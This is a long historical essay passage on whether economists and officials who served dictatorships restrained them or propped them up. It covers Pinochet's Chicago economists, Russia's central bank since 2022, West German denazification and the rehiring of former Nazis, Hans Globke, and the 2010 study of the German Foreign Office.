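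In June 1979 Chile's government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar to bring inflation down further. Chilean prices kept rising faster than foreign ones, partly because the law tied public wages to past inflation. Imports became cheap, exporters struggled, and Chile borrowed dollars to cover the trade deficit. When the government finally devalued in June 1982, these debts rose sharply in pesos, and firms and banks failed. Output fell by 14.1 per cent and unemployment passed 25 per cent.

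Friedman had criticised this type of exchange rate for decades. But when he visited again in November 1981, he too was evasive about Chile's, even though he held no post there and could leave whenever he liked. Edwards and Montes suggest that he had realised the government would not change course and was afraid of setting off a crisis.

### Letelier's charge and the economists' replies

A later official commission recorded 38,254 people whom Pinochet's regime had imprisoned and tortured. By official counts, the regime killed or disappeared a little over 3,000 people.

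Orlando Letelier, who had been Allende's ambassador in Washington and then a minister, thought the economists shared responsibility for the junta's repression. In "The 'Chicago Boys' in Chile", published in *The Nation* in August 1976, he attacked the habit of treating the economic programme as a technical matter and the torture as an unrelated embarrassment. He called repression for the majority and economic freedom for a few "two sides of the same coin". He argued that the programme took income from workers and gave it to owners. Wage earners' share of national income had fallen from 62.9 per cent in 1972 to 38.2 per cent in 1974. Chileans would never have accepted this freely, he argued, so the junta could impose it only by killing, jailing and silencing people.

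Letelier also doubted that the market was free. The junta had outlawed the national union federation and set wages by decree. When it stopped controlling the price of milk in 1975, shoppers paid 40 per cent more and farmers received 22 per cent less, because two companies controlled the processing. Three weeks after the essay appeared, agents of Pinochet's secret police killed Letelier and his colleague Ronni Moffitt with a car bomb in Washington.

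Friedman had already answered this kind of charge in *Newsweek*. He wrote that he disagreed profoundly with Chile's political system, but that giving its government economic advice was no more evil than a doctor helping it end a plague. The comparison holds only if the economic policies could work without repression, which Letelier denied.

Friedman gave a better reply in a letter to the University of Chicago's student newspaper, arguing that military juntas sometimes gave way to democracy but that he knew of no communist regime that had. He thought Chile's chance of returning to democracy depended heavily on economic recovery, so good economic advice would help both ordinary people and the cause of freedom. The contrast with communism looked stronger in 1975 than after 1989, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it. He also complained that nobody had protested when he visited the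 Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which was a fair point about his critics but did not support his argument for advising Chile.

In August 1976 Friedman wrote to Pinochet on behalf of Fernando Flores, one of Allende's ministers, who had spent almost three years in prison camps. The military released Flores at about that time, though Edwards and Montes do not show that the letter was the reason.

Sergio de Castro, who became finance minister at the end of 1976, had far more opportunity to restrain the regime. He said in the documentary that he had known nothing of the killings, much as Speer had said about the murder of the Jews. Yet foreign officials kept complaining about the repression, and de Castro admitted that he had never mentioned their complaints to Pinochet. He added that he would have served even if he had known about the killings. He therefore cannot be credited with restraining the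 regime, since he never tried to.

Some of the economists' own remarks support Letelier. Rolf Lüders, who became finance minister after the 1982 crisis, told the film-makers that an authoritarian state had been "necessary to make the change that was made". Bunk's *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered On Augusto Pinochet’s Dictatorship* quotes Gary Becker, a Chicago professor, as writing that his students' "willingness to work for a cruel dictator" was among the best things to have happened to Chile.

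Letelier was probably right that no elected government could have carried out the 1975 programme that quickly. But the killing was worst in the months after the coup, when the economists still had little power, so the programme relied on the repression more than it caused it. The reforms did not need repression permanently, since elected governments kept them after 1990 and took some of them further.

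### Chile and its statistical double

Economists still disagree about whether Pinochet's government made Chile richer. Several have used the synthetic control method, which compares a country with a weighted average of other countries. They choose the weights so that the average matches the country before a change, and treat any gap that appears afterwards as the estimated effect of that change.

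Escalante (2022), in *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle*, compared Chile with a weighted average of Panama (53 per cent), Uruguay (44 per cent) and Argentina (3 per cent) that matched Chile up to the coup. By 1975 Chile's real income per head was almost 1,500 dollars below that average. It did not overtake the average until 1988, fifteen years into the dictatorship.

Archbridge Institute's *Chicago Boys* (2026), a policy brief from a free-market think tank, reaches a more favourable result by dating the reforms from 1982. On its figures, Chile was about 17 per cent poorer than its double in 1981 but 30 per cent richer by 1992. The brief attributes the bad years to central planning under the military and the good ones to the Chicago economists. This dating is hard to defend, because by 1982 the economists had been cutting spending, selling state firms and lowering tariffs for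 years. The exchange rate that most of them had defended was also about to wreck the banks. If the reforms began in 1975, the economists share responsibility for the bad years.

Ormeno and Korolev (2024), in *Synthetic Control Method with Pre-Trends*, found a problem that also affects Escalante's result. When they pretended that the coup had happened in 1970, Chile was already falling behind its double by 1972, under Allende. The effect attributed to Pinochet in a comparison that starts in 1973 therefore includes a decline that he inherited. They then used a shorter matching period and 87 possible comparison countries, and Chile stayed close to this double until about 1980, when the double dropped behind. Adding five more countries changed the result again, and the double went from mainly Niger, Nigeria, Kenya and the Bahamas to mostly Malawi and Bangladesh.

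Ormeno and Korolev advise caution about all these estimates, including their own. There is no good evidence that the programme had made Chileans richer by 1980, although its supporters can fairly say that much of the benefit came later. Growth averaged nearly 7 per cent a year from 1984 to 1989. Hernán Büchi, who became finance minister in February 1985, kept the peso cheap to help exporters.

### The plebiscite of 1988

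Chile adopted a new constitution in 1980, after a vote held under the dictatorship. It provided for a plebiscite in 1988 on whether Pinochet should rule for another eight years.

By then Friedman had changed his argument. He wrote in *Newsweek* in January 1982 that Chile's free-market policy would not last unless civilians replaced the generals, because an economy could not stay free without political freedom. If so, a dictatorship is a bad place to start liberalising an economy. The generals took over failing banks during the crisis, but they returned to market policies afterwards and kept to them until they left office.

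On 5 October 1988 about 55 per cent of voters voted against keeping Pinochet in power. The economy was growing by 7.3 per cent a year, and he accepted the result. Chile supports the economists' claim much better than Spain does, because Pinochet, unlike Franco, lost power while he was alive, and he lost it during a boom.

But it is hard to find evidence in Chile for the middle step of the economists' argument, that growth creates independent interests. The coalition that beat Pinochet consisted largely of parties older than the coup, and many of its leaders had been in prison or exile. Large protests had begun after the economic collapse of 1982, when the economists' policy had failed. Büchi, the candidate who represented the reforms, lost the 1989 presidential election to Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat.

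Growth may have mattered more by making defeat acceptable to the losers. Before the election, the regime and the opposition agreed on 54 changes to the constitution, which widened political rights and left the economic reforms unchanged. Pinochet's supporters could give up power without expecting to lose their property. Escalante (2025), in *Por la Razón o La Fuerza*, thinks the same assurance explains much of Chile's later growth, because democratic governments kept strengthening the limits on what the state could seize.

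### Russia's central bank after February 2022

Economic growth did not bring political freedom to Russia. The economy grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1999 to 2008, while Vladimir Putin took control of national television and abolished elections for regional governors. Defenders of Russia's economic officials now claim only that these officials protect the public from the consequences of Putin's decisions.

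Elvira Nabiullina has run Russia's central bank since 2013. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western governments froze much of the bank's foreign reserves, and the rouble fell sharply in a panic that later passed. On 28 February the bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent to encourage people to keep their savings in roubles. Exporters also had to convert 80 per cent of their foreign earnings into roubles, according to Central Banking's *Putin demands export payments in rubles*.

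The bank had prepared for sanctions well in advance. Oman Observer's *The woman steering Russia's war economy* reports that the share of dollars in the bank's reserves fell from over 40 per cent to about 11 under Nabiullina. Russia had also built its own alternative to SWIFT, the international messaging system for banks, and could process card payments without Visa and Mastercard.

In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Nabiullina had tried to resign over the invasion and that Putin had told her to stay. It cited four people who knew of the discussions, according to NDTV's *Russia Central Bank Chief Wanted Out Over Ukraine, Putin Said No* (2022). According to The Hill's *Putin ordered Russian central banker to stay on job*, some of them said that leaving would have looked like a betrayal of Putin. The Kremlin had already denied a rumour that she had asked to go. In *The banker’s dilemma* (2022),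 by the Russian news site Meduza, eight current and former employees of the bank also said they did not believe the story.

A few officials left. Anatoly Chubais, who had led Russia's privatisations in the 1990s and was now Putin's climate envoy, quit in March and went abroad without publicly explaining why. Boris Bondarev, a diplomat in Geneva, resigned in May and said he was ashamed of his country. The war continued. Staying also had personal consequences for Ksenia Yudaeva, one of the senior officials who remained at the bank. The economist Konstantin Sonin told Meduza that he never wanted to speak to her again.

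One of the former employees told Meduza that it was foolish to think Nabiullina's departure would make the Kremlin change course in Ukraine, but that worse management of the bank would certainly hurt millions of Russians. Both claims may well be true. But if a weaker governor would have done so much damage to the economy, then Nabiullina's work has supported the army's budget as well as the public's living standards.

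Nabiullina's decisions do good and harm at the same time, whereas Lösener's exemptions and persecuting clauses were separate pieces of text. A stable rouble protects pensioners' savings, but it also lets the state pay its soldiers in money they will accept. In October 2024 the central bank raised its rate to 21 per cent, above the emergency level of 2022, and held it there until the following June. Borrowing at such rates can ruin households and ordinary firms, but it affects the army much less because the state budget funds it.

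Putin evidently values Elvira Nabiullina. Between first attacking Ukraine in 2014 and June 2024, he replaced a series of ministers and generals but kept her as head of the central bank, according to Fortune's *How Russia central bank chief kept wartime economy alive* (2024).

### What would tell liberalising from stabilising

Growth figures alone cannot show whether an economist is loosening a dictatorship or propping it up, because a country can grow richer in either case. It would help to know whether arrests and censorship eased as incomes rose under the same ruler, and not only after he died, and what newly rich business owners did with their money. The middle step of the argument would have some support if they paid for opposition newspapers and lawyers rather than the ruler's campaigns.

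Rulers' private papers could show why they appointed these economists and whether they worried about the political effects. Researchers could also compare many dictatorships that faced similar crises to see whether those that reformed lasted longer than those that did not. Spain and Chile are too few cases to settle this, and people remember them partly because both ended in democracy.

The best evidence about an individual official would come from moments when the ruler badly needed help. Pinochet needed competent economists in 1982, and Putin needed a competent central banker in March 2022. An economist who wanted to liberalise the regime could have asked for a political concession in return, such as the release of prisoners. A central banker who wanted only to protect the public could have tried to separate that work from paying for the war, and the bank's files would show whether she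 ever refused to give the government money. Schacht's Reichsbank refused at the end of 1938, but by then the weapons had already been built.

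## Denazification and the return of the old officials in West Germany

In 1945 the Allies had to decide which German officials to keep. Putin's successors would face the same decision about his economists and officials if his government fell, though on a much smaller scale. About 8.5 million Germans had belonged to the Nazi Party, according to the Allied Museum, including many of the people who knew how to run a tax office or a court. The Nuremberg courts tried only a small number of people, but millions of others went through denazification, a political screening that began with a form and could end before a panel of local Germans.

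### From the questionnaire to the panel

American and British planners wrote the first denazification questionnaire in the spring of 1944, as Dack recounts in *Everyday Denazification in Postwar Germany* (2023). The version the American army printed in May 1945 had 131 questions, mostly about a person's career, finances, military service and membership of Nazi organisations. Anyone who wanted a responsible job in government or a leading business had to complete it. More than 20 million people filled in at least one of the Allies' forms. Allied officers checked the answers against captured party records, and anyone who gave a false answer could face a military tribunal.

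At first the officers applied fixed rules. A man who had held a certain party office, or joined before a certain date, lost his job automatically, whatever his reasons for joining. Leßau's *Die Praxis der Entnazifizierung* explains that the planners wanted to keep people who might sabotage the new state out of influential posts, and accepted that this would be unfair to some individuals. In the second half of 1945 the Allies dismissed hundreds of thousands of people, which threatened to bring whole businesses to a halt. That winter the western Allies began to change the procedure so that examiners could consider individual circumstances.

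In 1946 the Allies began handing the screening over to Germans. The American zone alone had 545 panels with 22,000 staff, according to The Insider. They sorted people into five categories, which the Allied Control Council's *Control Council Directive No. 38* (1946) set out for all four zones that October:

1. Major offenders
2. Offenders, meaning activists, militarists and profiteers
3. Lesser offenders, who went on probation
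4. Followers
5. Exonerated persons

The penalties for serious offenders included the loss of public office, pension and the vote. To be exonerated under the Allied Control Council's definition, a person had to have not only shown a passive attitude but also actively resisted the regime as far as he could and suffered for it.

### Testimonials

People who came before a panel collected letters from colleagues, clergymen and neighbours. Germans called these letters *Persilscheine*, after a brand of washing powder. According to KIT, the successor to the university in Karlsruhe, professors there submitted letters saying that they had joined the party reluctantly, rejected it in confidential conversations and helped people the regime was persecuting. Above all, they claimed to have kept politics out of their work. A letter from a Jew was especially valuable, and Hassia Judaica's *A few annotations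 regarding "denazification"* reports that quite a few people asked a Jewish man named Joseph Strauss for one.

This procedure rewarded people who claimed inner opposition, because a panel could check a man's memberships but not his thoughts. If he had joined the party in 1937, denying it was risky because the examiners might have his membership card. It was much safer to admit it and say that he had joined under pressure and privately despised the regime. Weizsäcker's judges had refused to accept such explanations without full corroboration, but a panel often had little to go on except letters from people the man had chosen, who sometimes needed letters themselves.

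The form also gave people little reason to discuss anything worse than membership. Leßau found that no version included questions about what they had known of the regime's crimes or whether they had taken part in everyday persecution. In the British zone, one person in three voluntarily attached an explanatory letter. Some of these letters mentioned concentration camps and forced labour, but most writers tried to reconcile their memberships with a respectable life story.

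An official who had disapproved only in private did not meet the legal test for exoneration, but he rarely needed to. A panel that partly believed him could class him as a follower, and followers usually paid a fine and went back to work.

*Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the official figures. The law in the American zone applied to 3,623,112 people. Amnesties covered 2,504,686 of them, and denazification panels handled 950,126 cases. The panels classed about 24,000 people as major offenders or offenders, which was 2.5 per cent of the cases they handled and less than 1 per cent of the people to whom the law applied. In the French zone, major offenders and offenders made up 0.1 per cent of the cases examined. The British military government handled these two categories itself and did not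 publish the figures, so nobody can compare the zones properly.

The historian Lutz Niethammer called the panels factories for producing followers. But the introduction to *After Nazism* (Zarusky, Schrafstetter and Schlemmer 2021) argues that they also imposed substantial fines, publicised Nazi crimes and kept former Nazis out of public life in the first years after the war. Dack adds that the screening made millions of people account for their own decisions and rehearse the story of a non-Nazi life. This probably helped democracy, since people who had sworn that they always opposed Hitler could not easily praise him afterwards. But it also taught officials to describe their service in the way that most excused them.

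### The law of 1951

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, left parliament to decide what would happen to the dismissed officials. Article 131 called for a law on people who had been in public service on 8 May 1945 and had since lost their posts for reasons outside the normal civil service rules. They included people the Allies had dismissed, officials who had fled from the East, career soldiers and the staff of ministries that no longer existed.

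Parliament passed the law in April 1951 with no votes against it. Career officials gained a right to a pension, or to payments until they found a suitable post. Public employers had to reserve about a fifth of their posts for people covered by the law. The Insider attributes the law to a shortage of qualified staff, public pressure and the growing conflict with the Soviet Union. Parliament also compensated officials whom the Nazis had dismissed.

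The law excluded most former members of the Gestapo and anyone a panel had classed as a major offender or offender. But the panels had put very few people in those two categories. A ruling that a man had been only a follower, perhaps based on letters from his friends, now helped him secure his pension or return to office.

### What the ministries found in their own files

The justice ministry published its historical study in 2016. According to The Local's *Most of post-war justice ministry were Nazis* (2016), 90 of the 170 leading lawyers who worked at the ministry between 1949 and 1973 had been members of the Nazi Party, and 34 of those 90 had also belonged to the SA, its paramilitary force. The article also reports that the share of former party members among senior officials reached 77 per cent in 1957, higher than under Hitler. The Irish Times' *'Rosenburg File' exposes Nazi influence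 in postwar Germany* applies the 77 per cent only to department heads in criminal justice and says they had had careers in the Third Reich.

When asked about their part in the Holocaust, the justice officials usually said they had known nothing, had followed orders, or had prevented worse crimes by staying, according to Universal Curiosity's *Germany's post-war justice ministry was infested with Nazis protecting former comrades* (2016). Christoph Safferling, who co-wrote the study, said he never found words of regret in the files. The ministry seldom hired lawyers who had gone into exile or joined the resistance.

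In *After Nazism*, the historian Andreas Wirsching reports that the share of former Nazi party members among the interior ministry's senior staff rose as Allied influence declined and the 1951 law took effect. It peaked at 67 per cent in 1961, when 47 per cent of senior staff had belonged to the SA. Only 5 to 7 per cent were former SS members. The Foreign Office also took back many of its old diplomats.

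Party membership is a crude measure of what someone had done. Only about 4 per cent of the interior ministry's leading officials had joined before 1933, and many later members were probably careerists. But Karl Hettlage, Speer's right-hand man, never joined the party and became state secretary in the finance ministry in 1959. The American Historical Association (2025) explains that German historians therefore distinguish "formal" guilt, based on membership, from "material" guilt, based on what a person did. In most ministries of the 1950s, half of the officials or more were formally guilty, and a smaller group was materially guilty.

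Gerhard Scheffler belonged to that smaller group. He had been mayor of Posen, in the part of Poland that Greiser ran, and Wirsching writes that he was clearly involved in the extermination policy there. After the war he lived under the name Dr Otto Jungfer. In 1949 a denazification committee classed him as exonerated, and the next year the interior ministry hired him without asking about his past. By 1956 he headed its department for social affairs. Friedrich Rippich, a former SS officer who had run a district in occupied Poland, applied to the same ministry from Argentina and was hired.

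### Hans Globke

A count of party members would also leave out Hans Globke, the most famous of the officials who returned. He applied to join in 1940, but the party turned him down, reportedly because he had belonged to the Catholic Centre Party. He worked for the Prussian interior ministry from 1929 and then for its successor, the Reich ministry, until 1945. From 1953 to 1963 he ran Konrad Adenauer's chancellery, which made him one of the most powerful people in West Germany.

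In 1936 Globke and his superior Wilhelm Stuckart published the first commentary on the Nuremberg Laws, a guide for the officials who had to apply them. Stuckart was ill, so he wrote only the introduction and Globke wrote the rest. Globke's defenders attributed the racist language to Stuckart and said Globke had read the laws narrowly, which helped some people in mixed marriages. Globke also passed information to Konrad von Preysing, the Catholic bishop of Berlin, and knew about the plans to overthrow Hitler. Jakob Kaiser and Otto Lenz, who had been close to the plotters, said he would have received a senior post if the coup had succeeded. In 1947 a panel classed him as exonerated.

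Some of this defence is credible. A commentary that read the law narrowly could keep a family out of danger, as Lösener's narrower definitions did, and Globke could not have warned the bishop about the ministry's plans if he had resigned. Kaiser and Lenz had taken real risks under Hitler, so their word deserves more weight than an ordinary testimonial, although both, like Globke, later held high office under Adenauer.

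Globke did more than write the commentary. In 1938 he drafted the rules that forced most Jews to add "Israel" or "Sara" to their names. This made Jews easier to identify, and it is hard to see whom it could have protected. In late 1932 he had also overseen Prussian rules that made it harder for people of Jewish descent to adopt less recognisable surnames. Hitler was not yet in power, so Globke cannot have been softening a Nazi measure. Frick, Hitler's interior minister, praised him in 1938 as the most capable official in the ministry, so any claim that Globke prevented more harm than he caused must also count the harm his competence did.

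The exit premise also fails, because Globke stayed at his desk until the end even though, as he testified at Stuckart's trial in 1948, he had known the regime was murdering Jews in large numbers. His best justification for staying would be the warnings he gave the Church, but nobody has shown how many people they saved.

In 1963 an East German court tried Globke in his absence and sentenced him to life in prison. East Germany wanted to portray the Bonn government as fascist, and West Germans could dismiss the trial as propaganda. Globke retired with Adenauer that October.

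### The chancellery study of 2025

*Das Kanzleramt*, a study of the chancellery by four historians, appeared in April 2025. The government paid for it, but Mentel (2025), one of the four, writes in *Das Kanzleramt und der Nationalsozialismus* that he gave the chancellery no advance notice of his findings.

The book weakens the claim that Adenauer had nobody else to hire. The historian Patrick Wagner notes in his review that in 1949 the joint administration of the American and British zones had plenty of qualified people with little or no Nazi past. Globke chose mainly conservative lawyers like himself, who had adapted to Hitler's ministries or built careers in them. He said he did not recruit "real criminals". The chancellery expected its officials to present themselves as unpolitical experts and preferred not to know the details of what they had done.

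Gunnar Take, who wrote the part on personnel, calls Globke's long tenure one of many signals to people with a Nazi past. The book's editors add that Globke showed most West Germans how they could describe themselves as people who had gone along but harmed nobody and inwardly opposed the regime. The chancellery thus gave official respectability to a claim the panels had heard thousands of times. Wagner finds this account of Globke's public role convincing, but thinks historians can still disagree about how to judge his actions under Hitler.

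### Whether democracy needed them

The argument for rehiring is that it was too risky for a new democracy to make enemies of its most experienced officials. Weimar had suffered from officials who despised it, and hundreds of thousands of trained people left without work or pensions might have become a dangerous opposition. West Germany gave them their careers back on condition that they accepted democratic rules, and most did. Scheffler admitted in private that he took little pleasure in the new democracy, but he tried never to attract attention and enjoyed a good salary.

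The Institute for Contemporary History's *German Federal Chancellary* suggests that people with Nazi pasts may even have made democracy more acceptable to a population shaped by dictatorship and war. This is plausible but almost impossible to test, because there is no comparable case of a West Germany that hired other people. East Germany's interior ministry operated with a staff that was 14 per cent former Nazis, according to The Local, but it served another dictatorship. The chancellery could clearly have found other staff, because it needed relatively few. Replacing experienced officials in every court, school and tax office would have been much harder.

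The same officials also protected people who had committed crimes. Those in the justice ministry shielded each other from prosecution, as Zeller reports in *Most post-WWII German justice officials were ex-Nazis*. West German courts convicted 6,498 people of Nazi crimes between 1945 and 2007, according to bpb's *Wegen NS-Verbrechen rechtskräftig durch deutsche Gerichte Verurteilte von 1945 bis 2007* (2015).

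An especially damaging change in the law came in 1968, when parliament passed a technical act on minor offences. Officials under Eduard Dreher, a former Nazi prosecutor, had prepared it in the justice ministry. One clause reduced the maximum sentence for accomplices to murder who had not shared the killers' base motives, such as racial hatred. The lower maximum brought a shorter time limit for prosecution, which had already run out for Nazi crimes. Someone who had helped to murder Jews could now escape punishment if prosecutors could not prove that he hated them, so a defendant's lack of Nazi beliefs helped him more in court than it had at Nuremberg. Prosecutors had to abandon cases against many officials who had organised murders from their desks. Nobody has proved that Dreher intended this.

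Old attitudes affected other policies too. Scheffler's department wanted a new welfare law to allow the forced detention of adults it considered "at social risk", and the Constitutional Court struck that provision down in 1967. The Local reports that a judge tried to have Jews who had returned from Israel deported as illegal immigrants. The attempt mostly failed because the government feared the reaction abroad, but four people had to leave. The chancellery obstructed equal rights for women in family law and used public money for covert election advertising for Adenauer's party.

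It is harder to say how much of this came from Nazism. Wagner thinks the chancellery study sometimes judges the 1950s by today's ideals and traces policies too directly to officials' pasts. Many West Germans opposed equality in marriage, as did people in countries that had never had a Nazi government. He suggests comparing the chancellery of 1955 with Downing Street. That objection applies much less to the lawyers who protected their former colleagues.

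### The price of having served

Most officials who had served Hitler lost a few years of their careers and perhaps paid a fine. Those years could be frightening, since nobody knew in 1946 that the exclusion would be temporary. But people who had spent twelve years in exile had usually lost much more, and the ministries did little to bring them back. The American Historical Association concludes that in reintegrating former Nazis, West Germany excluded their victims and rejected the victims' calls for justice.

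An official in a later dictatorship who knew this history would have reason to stay. If the regime survived, he would keep his post, and if it fell, he could collect some letters and say that he had prevented worse, without any record of having done so. Lenient treatment may lead officials to abandon a failing dictator sooner, since they would not expect to be ruined. But West Germany could have offered its old officials pensions and ordinary jobs without putting so many of them in charge of ministries.

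Some officials faced consequences later, as the public became less tolerant of their pasts. Hans Filbinger, who had been premier of Baden-Württemberg for almost twelve years, had to resign in 1978 over his part in a 1945 death sentence against a deserter. He argued that what had been lawful then could not be unlawful now.

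## The 2010 historians' report on the German Foreign Office

For 25 years after Filbinger lost his office in 1978, the German Foreign Office continued to honour former Nazis when they died. In May 2003 its staff magazine printed a tribute to Franz Nüßlein, a retired consul general who had been a Nazi lawyer with power over life and death in occupied Prague. Marga Henseler, a retired interpreter who had known him then, wrote to complain to the foreign minister, Joschka Fischer. Her letter did not reach him, so she wrote to the chancellor. In September Fischer ordered the ministry to stop honouring anyone who had belonged to the Nazi Party or its organisations (Mentel 2018, *Die Debatte um „Das Amt und die Vergangenheit" und ihre Folgen*).

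Few people noticed until January 2005, when the ministry published no tribute to Franz Krapf, a former SS man who had become a prominent West German ambassador. A retired colleague, Heinz Schneppen, complained in a newspaper. More than a hundred former diplomats then paid for a large death notice of their own, and some serving officials criticised Fischer in an open letter. That July Fischer appointed a commission of historians to study the ministry's role under Hitler, how it had dealt with that past since 1951, and how many officials from the Hitler years had stayed.

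The commission ended up with four members: Eckart Conze and Norbert Frei from Germany, Peter Hayes from the United States and Moshe Zimmermann from Israel. Two others, Klaus Hildebrand and Henry Turner, had left because of illness. Twelve researchers worked for the commission. Its 880-page book, *Das Amt und die Vergangenheit* ("The Ministry and the Past"), came out in October 2010 and sold about 80,000 copies.

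### What the commission found

The German Historical Institute (2011) published a summary of the book by Frei and Hayes alongside other historians' reviews. They say the ministry adapted to Hitler almost at once. In March 1933 it revived a special desk for matters involving both domestic and foreign policy, and a career diplomat took charge of defending the new persecution to other countries. Nearly all the diplomats wanted to throw off the Treaty of Versailles and recover Germany's lost territory, and most of the senior ones shared the antisemitism of their class.

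In 1938 Weizsäcker told the Swiss envoy in Paris that the Jews had to leave Germany or they would sooner or later face complete annihilation. Yet he blocked several proposals that would have helped them emigrate. Christopher Browning, who wrote the first study of the ministry's Jewish desk, adds in his review that in the summer of 1938 Weizsäcker tried to prevent emigration talks with George Rublee, who represented an international conference on refugees. Hitler and Göring overruled him and allowed the talks. This is hard to reconcile with Weizsäcker's claim that he had stayed to prevent worse, because here he wanted a harsher course than Hitler did.

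The best-known document in the book is an expense report. Felix Benzler, a career diplomat who represented the ministry in occupied Serbia, wanted to be rid of 8,000 Jews. In October 1941 the ministry sent Franz Rademacher, the head of its Jewish desk, to Belgrade. On his expense report he gave the reason for the trip as "liquidation of Jews in Belgrade". Rademacher evidently saw no need to hide this from the people who would process the form. Another reviewer, Holger Nehring, concludes that every secretary and registrar in the ministry could have known of its involvement in the murders. That is a lot to infer from one form. The evidence about the senior staff is better, because the reports of the Einsatzgruppen, with their counts of the dead, circulated among the department heads.

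It is harder to say how many diplomats opposed the regime. Frei and Hayes rely on a list by Fritz Kolbe, who managed an ambassador's office and had been passing secret documents to American intelligence since August 1943. In April 1945 he assessed for the Americans 241 employees who had still been in Berlin in late March. Of the 104 who were not clerical staff, he thought 9 were anti-Nazi and fit to keep their jobs. He would have kept another 28 provisionally after a warning and dismissed the remaining 67. The list is one man's judgment and leaves out everyone posted abroad, but Kolbe wrote it before the diplomats had begun collecting testimonials, and he did not belong to their part of the service.

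Frei and Hayes think that no more than about ten of the 6,500 people who worked for the ministry in 1943 were genuine resisters. One was Gerhart Feine of the German mission in Budapest, who worked with the Swiss vice-consul in the autumn of 1944 to place 50,000 Jews under Swiss diplomatic protection.

### The legend of the resisting ministry

In the first months after the war, three other diplomats gave the Americans much more generous lists. Herbert Blankenhorn named 30 "outspoken opponents of the regime", including himself. Emil von Rintelen described 28 colleagues as reserved or critical, and Erich Kordt named 40 whose opposition he called unquestionable. Of the 83 people named, 70 appear on only one list and 3 on all three. Only one of Kolbe's nine anti-Nazis appears on any of them. If so many diplomats had been outspoken, their colleagues should have agreed more about who they were.

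Wilhelm Melchers, who had run the ministry's Near East desk, told a more useful story during his denazification in February 1946. He wrote that he had discussed the staff with Adam von Trott two days before the attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944, and that Trott had said the ministry was still "healthy" at its core. The regime had executed Trott for his part in the plot, so nobody could check this with him. Melchers also described Weizsäcker as a central figure in the conspiracy.

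When the Americans prepared to try Weizsäcker, Melchers, Kordt and others built this into a defence of the whole profession. In their version, the career diplomats were unpolitical servants of the state who had stayed to prevent worse, and newcomers brought in by Ribbentrop had carried out the ministry's part in the murders. Weizsäcker was convicted, but much of the German public believed the story. As late as 1979, a Foreign Office pamphlet claimed that the ministry had tenaciously resisted the Nazis' plans but could not prevent the worst.

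Blankenhorn and Melchers also influenced hiring in the new Foreign Office, which West Germany founded in 1951. The number of former party members in its higher service rose from 58 in 1950 to 325 in 1954, when their share was larger than it had been in 1937. *Mehr als Historikergeplänkel* (Brechtken 2015) recounts how Konrad Adenauer defended the policy in private. He said he would not have gone on working under the Nazis himself, but he thought a ministry full of well-meaning people who knew nothing about diplomacy would do the country more harm. The need for experienced diplomats does not explain all the hiring, since by 1952 more than half of the former party members in the higher service had never been diplomats before.

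The ministry was much less welcoming to people who had acted against Hitler. It never took Kolbe back, partly because of unproven rumours that he had helped drive an ambassador to suicide. Melchers blocked the return of Wolfgang zu Putlitz, who had defected to Britain in 1939, by citing what another dead colleague had supposedly said about him. But Nüßlein got a post after Czechoslovakia deported him as a war criminal in 1955, and the ministry hid his personnel file in a wall safe. Until 1969 one of its offices also drew up lists of Germans whom other countries wanted for war crimes, so that the Red Cross could warn them where they risked arrest.

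### Melchers and the Turkish Jews

Browning agreed with the book's main findings, most of which confirmed his own. He complained mainly that it distinguished too little between individual diplomats. His best example was Melchers, who really had prevented something worse.

When the SS proposed a measure against Jews from a particular country, the ministry's Jewish desk usually asked the desk for that region whether it objected. Melchers first used this consultation to save Palestinian Jews in German hands, by warning of possible reprisals against German settlers in Palestine. Later the ministry told Turkey to take back 2,400 Turkish Jews living in occupied France or see them deported, but Turkey showed no interest. Melchers argued that deporting them would give the enemy a propaganda victory and damage relations with a neutral country. He held out against the SS and the ministry's Jewish desk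 for seven months, until Turkey agreed to take back at least some of them.

Wartime files show that the influence and use premises both hold here. Melchers made no moral argument and kept his post. His success makes Weizsäcker's answer to Eichmann in March 1942 look worse, since a subordinate had objected on foreign policy grounds and won. Melchers had an easier case, though, because Germany badly wanted Turkey to stay neutral. But towards the end of his time as state secretary, Weizsäcker himself suggested that the ministry should always say the milder solution was preferable for foreign policy. Browning thinks both the court and historians might have judged him more kindly if he had done this earlier and persisted.

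The claim that Melchers did more good than harm is less secure. He also supported propaganda urging Arabs to kill Jews, and he wanted to promise Arab leaders a "solution" of the Jewish question that they would like. Browning concludes that Melchers saved more Jews than he harmed only because the British army stopped the Germans before they reached Palestine. Frei and Hayes acknowledge the rescue but call his reasons purely pragmatic. They suspect he later credited many colleagues with the cunning he himself had shown.

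### The critics and the replies

Johannes Hürter, who had also studied the officers of Army Group Centre, thought the book blamed "the diplomats" as a group for what particular people had done. Most of the men who ran the Jewish desk and most of the envoys heavily involved in deportations had come from Nazi organisations. Career diplomats mainly handled conventional diplomacy, although some, like Benzler, also took part in the crimes.

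The commission distrusted this distinction because Weizsäcker's defenders had relied on it, but it can be valid even if guilty people found it useful. Hürter also found the book inconsistent. It treated Trott, who joined the ministry in 1940, as not really belonging to it, yet counted Nazis who had joined only a few years earlier as part of it. Hürter accepts, however, that the traditional departments gave the Jewish desk important help, so the distinction does not clear the older men.

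The book also overstated how much the ministry had initiated. In one sentence, it states that the German Jews' fate was sealed on 17 September 1941, when Hitler met Ribbentrop. Most historians of the Holocaust instead describe a decision that developed over months, led by Hitler and the SS, while Ribbentrop was losing influence. The book also found that the ministry had little say in occupied Poland and the Soviet Union, where most of the murders took place. Richard Evans of Cambridge, whom Mentel quotes, thought the book exaggerated the ministry's active role throughout.

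The four historians replied that they had never described a straight path from the laws of 1933 to genocide. But Brechtken points to a passage where they call a March 1933 order to collect statistics on Jews in public life more or less the beginning of the road to the "Final Solution". The critics were right on this point. It also matters for judging the officials, because if the ministry had led the policy, its senior men could perhaps have stopped much of the killing. If it mainly supplied consent and diplomatic cover, they could save a particular group, as Melchers did, but probably not much more.

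Critics also objected to how the book was researched and written. Conze and Frei had spent a single day in the ministry's archive. The commission answered that the researchers had been responsible for archival work from the start, and that each chapter had gone back and forth between its drafters and a commission member. Brechtken still could not tell who had written what. He also found the book uneven, with twenty pages on wartime France but only five on Poland and Czechoslovakia. Hürter pointed out that the book's figure of 180,000 for the Jews of Hungary was much too low, because the Germans had deported 437,000 and murdered 320,000 of them on arrival at Auschwitz.

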